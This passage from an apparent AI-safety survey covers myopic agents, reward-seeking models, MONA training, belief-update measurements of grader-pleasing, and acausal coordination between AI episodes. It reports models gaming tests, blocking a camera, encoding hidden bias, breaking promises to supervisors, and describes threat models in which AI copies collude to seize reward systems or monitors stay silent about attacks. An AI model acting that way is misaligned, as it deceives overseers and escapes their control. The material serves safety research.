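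Surprisingly, cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step and selection had no longer a time horizon than the learners. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose five learners all cooperate, and after every step the program replaces the worst with a copy of the best. One learner switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the program replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy gets 0.5 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector gets −0.5. One step later, both defectors get −0.5 and the cooperators still get 0, so the program starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

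Learners that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, so their rewards tend to be higher, even though cooperating doesn't increase reward on the same step. Population-based training can therefore reveal the incentive either by selecting over a longer period than the learners consider or by picking up this correlation. To isolate the effect of the longer period, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning algorithm that maximized total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when intervals were longer than one step.

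Their remedy was context swapping, in which each learner takes one step in one copy of the environment and then moves to the next copy, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. Cooperation fell almost to the level of ordinary learners in most settings, but still reached 20% in groups of ten with one-step intervals. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another and stay similar. On the news site they didn't stay similar, because each copy's readers developed differently.

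### Cooperation at a discount of zero

To isolate the effect of the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no selection among learners. Their agent tracked its average reward for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. It chose at random on 10% of steps, so it took its less favored action on 5% of them. It gave future rewards no weight, which should make it completely myopic.

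If the agent mostly defects, its average reward for defecting approaches $0.95 \times (-0.5) + 0.05 \times 0.5 = -0.45$. The same calculation gives the other three values.

| | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| While it mostly defects | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| While it mostly cooperates | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in each row. The agent makes a mistake when it compares averages from different rows. If its average for defecting comes from when it mostly defected, and its average for cooperating comes from when it mostly cooperated, it compares −0.45 with −0.05 and prefers to cooperate.

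The agent is slow to correct this mistake because, once it prefers cooperating, it defects on only one step in twenty. Suppose it has defected 20 times for an average of −0.08, and its average for cooperating is −0.07. A random defection after a cooperation yields 0.5 and raises the average for defecting to about −0.05, so the agent now prefers to defect. But its next defection follows another defection and yields −0.5, which lowers the average to about −0.073. The agent goes back to cooperating, and about twenty steps pass before it defects at random again.

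In the runs where this happened, both averages were around −0.07. The agent cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues display, and most of the time in 10 of 30 runs overall. Extending runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 didn't end the cooperation, though nobody has proved it would last forever. In the runs where the agent settled on defection, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the values in the top row of the table. With context swapping, the agent didn't settle into mostly cooperating in any run.

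To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one false memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −0.5, and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. The example shows that setting the discount to zero isn't enough to make an agent ignore the future, but it doesn't show that Q-learning usually fails.

### What counts as an episode

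Training can encourage an AI to look beyond what its designers call an episode, though designers often assume it can't. Carlsmith warns against this assumption by separating two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The Q-learning agent's intuitive episode was one step, but the agent could still learn to give up reward in that step to get more in the next.

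Training encourages a language model to do some work early for the benefit of later predictions, even if each next-token prediction is called a separate episode. This is because, in the usual architecture, the calculations a model does at one token are also available at later ones.

Selection can also happen outside the training algorithm. If researchers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they create some pressure to sacrifice earlier games for the last. Researchers who try several training methods and keep whichever works best create a similar pressure, though Carlsmith expects it to be much weaker than the pressure from training itself.

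Even if designers know exactly how far into the future an action's effects can influence training, a model may optimize for later effects. Some people care about the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, even though evolution has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected people for those effects.

### Whose reward an agent might want

An AI that learns from rewards may come to want the reward itself rather than what its designers meant to encourage. Researchers call an AI a reward-seeker if it chooses the actions it believes will be rewarded. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen places reward-seekers in a broader family of AIs that want to score well under whatever process selects them, or want something very close to that.

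A coding agent might work through a long task one command at a time and get a single reward at the end. If it wants a high reward for the whole task, it is what Mallen calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker. A return-on-the-action seeker would care only about how strongly training will reinforce the command it is choosing now. A deployment influence-seeker would want developers to keep and deploy it, even if that meant giving up reward.

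An episode in Mallen's sense needn't match a single conversation. If the agent gets a separate reward for checking its own code, the checking is a separate episode. If several agents were rewarded for their combined work, all of it would be one episode.

In basic policy-gradient training, the amount by which training reinforces an action at step $t$ depends on its return, the discounted sum of rewards from then on:

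$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the coding agent gets only a final reward $R$ and there is no discounting, the return for every command is $R$. An agent that maximizes only the current command's return then behaves the same as one that maximizes reward over the whole task, so training does not favor either.

The difference matters for safety because taking over a company's computers with one command would be close to impossible, whereas an agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode could spread the attempt over many steps. An agent that cares only about single actions looks safer, unless the agent at one step can make deals with itself at other steps.

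Training can separate the goal of high returns from the goal of being reinforced if it rewards actions by different standards. Common algorithms may do this by accident. Many limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, often to around 20%, so past some point a higher return brings no more reinforcement. Training would then favor an agent that cared directly about being reinforced over one that took big risks for extremely high returns.

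An influence-seeker is harder to detect than either kind of agent that wants reward. Mallen describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would decline the offer, as would a schemer, which seeks to be selected only as a means to a long-term goal.

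The test works only if the AI believes the offer. Training an AI to pass it could teach the AI that such offers are false, or could favor influence-seekers and schemers over AIs whose problems developers would have noticed. Mallen thinks commercial pressure might lead developers to keep training until they no longer see a problem.

Mallen also doubts that an AI would keep narrow goals if it thought carefully about them. Suppose an agent cares mostly about its current reward and slightly about something in the distant future. The long-term goal may become dominant because it gives the agent a strong reason to shape what it will want later, while the goal of current reward gives it little reason to do so. The idea of reward may also stop making sense to an AI as its options grow, since an agent with full control over its reward process would have to decide what a high reward meant. Mallen calls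 such changes hard to predict, and acknowledges that short-term goals can also give an AI reasons to shape what it will later want.

### Training one step at a time

Developers could try to encourage concern for single actions by rewarding each action separately. *MONA* does this, with an overseer's approval in place of later rewards. Its experiments compare short and long horizons more directly than most because MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed mainly in horizon.

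In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, its measured rewards were lower, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

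In another, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The correct answer in this artificial data always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but called the same finances a cause for concern when the teacher was English. Changing the nationality on test applications sharply lowered this model's score but had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

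The third experiment used a grid world in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but agents with a one-step horizon didn't.

The overseer's approval can undo these results if it depends on what actually happens. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. Under MONA, the agent no longer gained anything from its own later rewards, but it still learned to convey nationality because the summary's tone affected the frozen model's decision, and therefore the approval.

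*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied approval from an imperfect learned model. In the published results for neural networks in the grid world, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA training with perfect approval. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have avoided cheating only because they hadn't learned to do much.

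MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. *MONA* also doesn't claim to control a model's goals. Training no longer rewards multi-step plans, but a model might pursue them for another reason, such as a goal it acquired earlier.

Training this way may also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn an effective strategy if its overseer can't see why the first step helps. The MONA paper therefore doesn't recommend the method for current systems and instead proposes it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

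### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which the model believes that pleasing the grader conflicts with doing what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such cases by changing what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

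Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, and it does sometimes reveal reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. But capable models often suspect that such a conflict between the user's request and the grader's preference is a test. One model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

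The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another set reverses these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how often the two copies used comprehensions.

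Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model shows feature $f$ after reading that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers the alternative. The gap in favor of the grader is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If 90% of the first copy's programs used comprehensions and 20% of the second copy's did, the gap would be 70 percentage points. Naming both parties matters because models otherwise infer that everyone agrees. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leaders supported the law, and wrote comprehensions too.

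Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding-style questions and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some kinds of task and uncertain in others.

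The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the work. Some copies of the model received documents in which the grader rewards finished work and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while other copies received documents in which these preferences were reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished work | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
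|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the 87% case as it had before reading any documents. It kept its word after learning that the grader rewards honesty, but learning that OpenAI's leaders want honesty made little difference. The late checkpoint's gap was also much larger than the early one's on a second task, which tempted models to falsify reports to regulators.

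The researchers checked the method on two models whose motives they already knew something about. Both came from Redwood Research and had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The model based on the open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an average gap on comprehensions of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that the first model had absorbed the training more deeply.

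Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's bias toward the grader. This means changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

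The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. A small gap could mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or that it failed to use what it had read. More capable models might also realize that someone has altered their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise respond.

These results are fairly strong evidence that training can make a model give more weight to its grader, but they don't show how far ahead the model plans. A model that seeks only its current reward would follow the grader's preferences, and so would a model with long-term plans that is trying to avoid correction. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seekers.

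### A myopic goal for any behavior

Better tests could separate more of these possibilities, but no record of behavior can show that an agent is safely myopic. Let $\pi$ be any way of behaving, and let $\pi(h)$ be the action it chooses after a history $h$ of everything the agent has seen and done. Define a utility for each step by

$$u(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

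An agent that maximizes $u$ at every step gives no weight to the consequences of its actions and behaves exactly as $\pi$ would. If $\pi$ is a ten-year plan to take over the power grid, the agent carries out the plan one step at a time, without regard to whether it succeeds.

The same construction works for non-temporal limits. Each step's utility depends only on what has already happened and on the action itself. A causal diagram of that choice has no path from the action to the utility through the grid, people's opinions or anything else in the world. The theorem on causal diagrams then implies that the agent has no instrumental control incentive over any of these things, but it still takes over the grid.

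This goal is contrived. Specifying it takes as much detail as specifying the whole takeover plan, so training is unlikely to produce it unless something else favors the plan. But this reply relies on what training tends to produce rather than on myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia* concedes that nobody has a precise account of myopic cognition, and expresses the hope that a better account would exclude such cases.

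A myopic goal can be dangerous without being contrived. The heating controller may still have an incentive to control the local grid, and the learner in Wei Dai's objection overwrites its recorded error even though it considers only the current question.

A preference for simple goals doesn't clearly favor myopic ones either. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins in those ten minutes, or of collecting as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward in training, and the one without a deadline may be simpler to learn.

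## Coordination between episodes that share a way of deciding

Even if training produces an agent that cares only about its own episode, copies of that agent in different episodes may together behave like one agent with long-range plans. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this in *Open Problems with Myopia* with an imaginary button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the current episode and gives the agent in the next episode −10. Not pressing it changes neither agent's reward.

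An agent that cares only about its own episode should press. Xu and Hubinger want agents that press reliably, because refraining resembles deceptive alignment, in which an agent gives up something now so that later versions of it can benefit. They describe three kinds of reasoning that could lead an agent to refrain even if it doesn't care about later episodes.

### Choosing as the last agent chose

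If every agent in the chain presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way can therefore conclude that refraining goes with a 9-point higher reward. Cooperating because agents who reason alike will choose alike is called superrationality.

Nobody can enforce the arrangement, because by the time an agent chooses, its predecessor has already acted, and its own choice affects only its successor. A CDT agent presses because it treats its predecessor's choice as fixed, and pressing adds a point either way. An EDT agent refrains because refraining is evidence that its predecessor also refrained, and an FDT agent refrains because it treats both choices as outputs of the same decision procedure.

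The agents don't have to be exact copies. Let $\delta$ be how much more likely the predecessor is to have pressed if the agent itself presses than if it refrains. Pressing gains 1 point and goes with an expected loss of $10\delta$, so an EDT agent refrains if

$$\delta > \tfrac{1}{10}$$

For example, an agent would refrain from pressing if it thought its predecessor was 60% likely to have pressed if the agent itself presses, and 45% likely if it doesn't. The first agent has no predecessor, so it would do better to press, but it may also refrain if it doesn't know that it is first.

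An EDT agent refrains only if it also doesn't know what its predecessor did. If it could see that its predecessor had refrained, its own choice would no longer be evidence about that, and it would press. A UDT agent could still refrain, because it follows the policy that looked best before it had seen anything. For the same reason, it leaves \$1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

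### Not knowing which episode this is

In Xu and Hubinger's second example, pressing gives −10 to every agent after the thousandth episode instead of to the next agent. Suppose an agent can't tell which episode it is in and thinks it has a probability $q$ of being one of those agents. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10q$, so the agent doesn't press if $q$ is above 10%. With 1,100 equally likely episodes, $q$ is about 9% and the agent presses, but with 1,200 it is about 17% and the agent doesn't.

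This is anthropic uncertainty, and it affects CDT agents too. The agent considers only what pressing would cause in its own episode, but it doesn't know which episode that is.

Xu and Hubinger give a simpler case with two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, who play a prisoner's dilemma. Alice's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
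| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Defecting never gives Alice less than cooperating, and it gives her more if Bob cooperates. Now suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions before assigning rewards. Each player's expected reward is then the average of the two numbers in the cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

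Cooperating is now better for Alice whatever Bob does. A smaller chance of a swap would also be enough. If the chance is $s$ and Bob cooperates, Alice expects 1 from cooperating and $2 - 3s$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $s$ is above one third.

Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules for a society because they don't know what position they will have in it. Similarly, an AI that can't tell training from deployment may behave deceptively in both if it expects to gain more in deployment than it gives up in training.

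### Paying for the chance to exist

The third kind of reasoning is named after a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails loses \$100 by paying and gains nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth an expected \$4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

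Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons, STOP and DEFERENCE. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the agent and gives the previous episode's agent 10. Since the agent already exists, stopping looks better by 2 points. But the previous episode's agent may be simulating it, and may let it exist only if it defers.

Deferring makes sense if the agent values existing more than what it gives up by deferring, or if it expects its own successor to defer. In a chain where everyone defers, each agent with a successor gives up 1 and receives 10, for a total of 9, compared with 1 for stopping. The predecessor might predict its successor's choice by reasoning about it, without running a simulation. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed AI might similarly ask whether it would have been deployed without deferring to earlier versions of itself. It might then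 give some weight to their goals, particularly if it would lose almost nothing by deferring a little.

### Which limits the agents can get around

Superrational cooperation requires agents that reason alike and know roughly who the others are and what they want. They must also be able to do each other favors that help the receiver more than they burden the giver. Cooperation from anthropic uncertainty requires less, because an agent that might be the one who gets hurt doesn't have to expect anything in return. Counterfactual mugging requires that somebody predict the agent and that the agent care about what happens in situations it already knows it isn't in.

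Agents that each care about only a limited region can still benefit from exchange. Suppose two heating controllers each count only the hours at 21 °C in their own room, and each can give the other 30 extra hours by giving up one of its own. Giving up an hour does not cause any gain for the controller that does it, but if the two reason alike and know about each other, both can give up the hour and end up 29 hours ahead. A thousand such controllers could act much like one controller that cared about a thousand rooms.

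Isolation protects against ordinary incentives by preventing an agent's effects from coming back to it. Superrational agents don't need their own effects to come back, as long as each can affect another's region. A complete seal would stop them, but BoMAI's door opens between episodes, so an agent in one episode could benefit a later one through the operator. Xu and Hubinger suggest that BoMAI might avoid superrational reasoning because it plans with only its most probable model of the world. A commenter replied that this discards only the less likely possibilities, so it wouldn't help with an agent that thinks it is *probably* in a simulation.

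A limit on causal channels can fail if one agent's forbidden effects become the next agent's starting point. Take the reader who clicks on 55% of calm stories and 50% of angry ones, but on 90% of angry stories the day after seeing one. Suppose each day's recommender counts only that day's clicks and treats her current tastes as given. Each one then shows her a calm story and gets 0.55 expected clicks. If the first recommender gave up 0.05 expected clicks to show her an angry story, every later one could get 0.9 by also showing her angry stories.

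Each recommender can see the reader's tastes, so an EDT recommender already knows whether another recommender has changed them for its benefit, and it has no reason to go first. A UDT recommender may go first, because a policy of going first makes it likely that the reader's tastes will already have changed when it meets her. Designers could prevent this by replacing her current tastes with a record from before any of the recommenders acted, but the recommenders would then choose stories based on an increasingly out-of-date picture of her.

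An LCDT agent treats other agents' decisions as fixed, so it has no superrational reason to cooperate. However, it is still vulnerable to anyone who can make it unsure whether it is a simulation.

Agents can cooperate without exceeding their individual budgets. A thousand research assistants with \$5 each can put \$5,000 into a shared project while each stays within its limit. A penalty on side effects has the same weakness if each agent is penalized only for its own small change and the harm comes from the combination. Whatever its objective, a quantilizer can multiply an action's probability under its base distribution by at most a fixed factor. But if several quantilizers choose separately, these factors multiply, just as they do when one quantilizer makes several choices in a row.

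### Agents too dumb to trade

Xu and Hubinger trace most of these problems to agents that are "too smart", so they suggest looking for what they call a dumb decision theory. An agent that used it would

1. defect against copies of itself and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem,
2. try to cheat on any deal with agents it can't interact with, and be unable to commit itself in advance,
3. never reason about which of several agents it might be,
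4. refuse every counterfactual mugging, and
5. never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, or build one.

CDT meets the first, second and fourth conditions and may meet the third. It fails the fifth, because agents with other decision theories do better on many problems and a CDT agent can foresee this. For example, if a predictor will read the agent's code tomorrow and then fill the boxes, the agent can cause the predictor to put in \$1,000,000 by rewriting itself today to take one box.

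This gives a CDT agent a reason to influence future predictions but not past ones. In the button problem, the predecessor has already chosen, so an agent that cares about only one episode gains nothing by rewriting itself to refrain. It would have a reason to rewrite itself if someone were going to predict its behavior later in the same episode, or if it also cared about later episodes.

The third condition is hard to state correctly. A commenter pointed out that an agent can be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give it a more specific belief, roughly that humans created it and that no other intelligence created or arranged those humans. The commenter doubted that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected making an agent reliably dumb in these ways to be about as hard as aligning it.

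That condition matters because a CDT agent can be led to cooperate by uncertainty about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem that thinks it may be a simulation run by the predictor. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put \$1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If it isn't, taking one box costs \$1,000. At even odds, one-boxing is better by an expected \$499,500, and it stays better as long as the chance of being a simulation is above about one in a thousand.

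The predictor may not need to run a simulation at all. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat anything certain to match its choice as something it might be. They extend this to looser connections with an example about twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

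$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

Dorothea's expected payoff is $3F(p)^2 + 2(1-p)$. Always defecting gives her about 2.08, while cooperating about 88% of the time gives her the maximum, about 2.19. An ordinary CDT agent defects, but one with Dorothea's beliefs can settle on that policy.

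Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind always exist if the other party's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If the behavior jumps as the policy changes, in some cases no reasonable beliefs work. CDT may also permit several policies, not all of them good.

A simulated agent must also care what the *real* agent receives to have a reason to take one box. If it wants reward only for whichever copy it is, and the simulation gives no reward, it has no reason to help. Whether a myopic agent has such a reason therefore depends on exactly how its goal is defined. An agent that wants "reward in episode 12" could benefit by acting well in a simulation of episode 12, but an agent that wants "reward in the episode I am in" could not.

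Xu and Hubinger also mention two proposals by Armstrong for preventing trade between oracles, *Acausal trade barriers* and *Oracles: reject all deals*. The second would use superrationality to make agents that reason alike all reject deals. Such a defense would be valuable for counterfactual oracles, which get a reward only if nobody reads their answer. An oracle that can write freely could add a few persuasive lines to a correct forecast without lowering its own reward. If people read them, those lines might make the world easier to predict for an oracle in another episode.

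### What learning from rewards favors

Training might produce agents that refuse such deals without anyone designing a decision theory for them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. For example, careful driving looks good when a self-driving car tries it on randomly chosen days, because other drivers can't anticipate it. If they know the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, and careful driving brings less benefit than the experiment suggested.

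Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 points in the transparent box. If the learner takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor puts 10 points in the opaque box with probability $p$. One-boxing is then worth $10p$ on average and two-boxing $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole is worth

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p$$

so the best policy is always to take one box, for 10 points. But at any fixed $p$, two-boxing looks better by 5.

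Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it uses is among the best available, given that the learner is following that policy. They prove that if the learner's estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles gets 5 points instead of 10. In a symmetric game against an opponent that shares its policy, the ratifiable policies are the Nash equilibria. A learner that settles therefore defects in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against its own copy and, by the same reasoning, presses Xu and Hubinger's button.

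This holds only if the learner keeps trying every action. A learner that never tries two-boxing may one-box forever. The theorem also covers only learners that settle on a policy, and Bell and colleagues show that some never do. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, their learners kept switching between moves, repeating each one for longer and longer stretches.

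A learner whose policy never settles can cooperate most of the time. If it averages all its past rewards for each action, it may keep returning to one-boxing through the same kind of cycle that kept Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent cooperating. Bell and colleagues' results don't rule this out.

Policy gradients, which Bell and colleagues leave to later work, push against cooperation more directly. In the same version of Newcomb's problem, the average update is proportional to

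$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi(a)] = 10p\,\nabla p - (10p+5)\,\nabla p = -5\,\nabla p$$

This makes one-boxing less likely, even though the policy's real value, $5 + 5p$, increases with $p$ and has gradient $+5\,\nabla p$. The missing $10\,\nabla p$ is the policy's effect on the predictor, which the method leaves out just as a stop-gradient would. For the button, the same calculation gives $+\nabla P(\text{press})$, so training makes pressing more likely.

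A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a similar argument to predict that reward-seeking agents trained with policy gradients will learn to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings, so the commenter doesn't expect such agents to collude if they were trained with other agents in sufficiently similar environments. The prediction doesn't cover methods that select whole policies, such as population-based training. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies instead of actions learn to take one box.

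The button also differs from real deception in a way that weakens this argument. An agent that refrains from pressing it gets one point less reward, so training removes that behavior. But an AI that hides bad aims for the sake of later versions does what its developers want during training and is rewarded for it, so training doesn't select against the disposition behind the good behavior. Training in isolated episodes doesn't discourage cooperation between episodes either, because the agent never has the opportunity to cooperate.

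Anthropic uncertainty has the same problem. An AI that acts as if it might be in training will usually do well in training, so the commenter expects little or no pressure against this kind of reasoning.

### Repaying the helpers

Suppose many copies of an AI each want a high reward for their own actions, and together they could take control of the system that hands out rewards. Whichever copies ended up in control could give themselves the maximum reward and ignore the copies that had helped. This is Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue a stranded man only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town, but he has nothing to gain by paying after they arrive. If training has produced agents that wouldn't reward their helpers, the other copies should expect nothing and refuse to help.

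Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because the AI would give up almost nothing by repaying its helpers. The hitchhiker has to part with his money, whereas an AI that controls its own reward system only has to enter a high number for each helper. Even a slight concern for the others, or a habit of honoring very good deals when doing so is easy, could be enough to make it repay them. He argues in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that the promise would be credible as long as a takeover looked feasible.

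There is still a free-rider problem. If every copy gets the maximum reward whether or not it helped, each would rather let the others risk getting caught. The copies in control could reward each copy according to its contribution, but they might judge the contributions badly.

AIs can make such deals without superrationality, for example by leaving messages for one another in a shared memory file or codebase. Mallen worries that one ambitious copy could recruit the rest by promising them reward, which would work as long as they believed the promise.

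They may not need to receive one. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026) asks whether an AI would act on rewards that somebody might provide much later. Whoever ends up in power could look through old records and reward the AIs that had helped. They could also reward simulated copies of the AI, which could sway an LCDT agent too. Mallen considers it plausible, but quite uncertain, that AIs would respond to such incentives.

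An AI that monitors another copy of itself and gets 1 point for reporting an attack has no ordinary reason to protect that copy. But suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that the attacker will one day control its reward and give 100 points to monitors that kept quiet. Silence is then worth 2 expected points, so it doesn't report the attack. If it placed no value on points beyond the first 10, silence would be worth only 0.2 expected points, and it would report the attack.

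This is why Mallen's main remedy is to give such AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate, and to make it credible that developers will stay in control. An AI that is nearly satisfied has little to gain from a distant promise. The remedy won't work on an AI that always wants more reward.

He also suggests training copies of an AI in situations that look identical, with each copy's reward function designed by different people, then deploying only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. The aim is an AI that responds only to its developers' incentives. Developers could also check an AI's written reasoning for signs that it is considering other people's rewards. Mallen mentions making AIs overestimate how likely developers are to stay in control, but he expects bad side effects and would mostly reserve this for monitors.

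A strict time limit would help here if the AI actually had one. An AI that optimizes only for reward received today gains nothing from reward that arrives next year. But an AI that optimizes for "the reward for this action" may accept a delay, because that objective doesn't specify when the reward must arrive.

### Concern for later models

An agent that refrains from pressing Xu and Hubinger's button may be coordinating with other episodes, or it may simply care what happens to its successor, which requires no coordination. A model that behaves well in training to keep its goals from being trained away doesn't need to coordinate either. It is acting on what its behavior will *cause* in later versions, so it doesn't have to expect anything from earlier ones.

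Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with a version of the button in which they convince the model that it is in the first episode. A model that refrains only because it expects its predecessors to have done the same should then press the button, while one that cares about its successors should still refrain.
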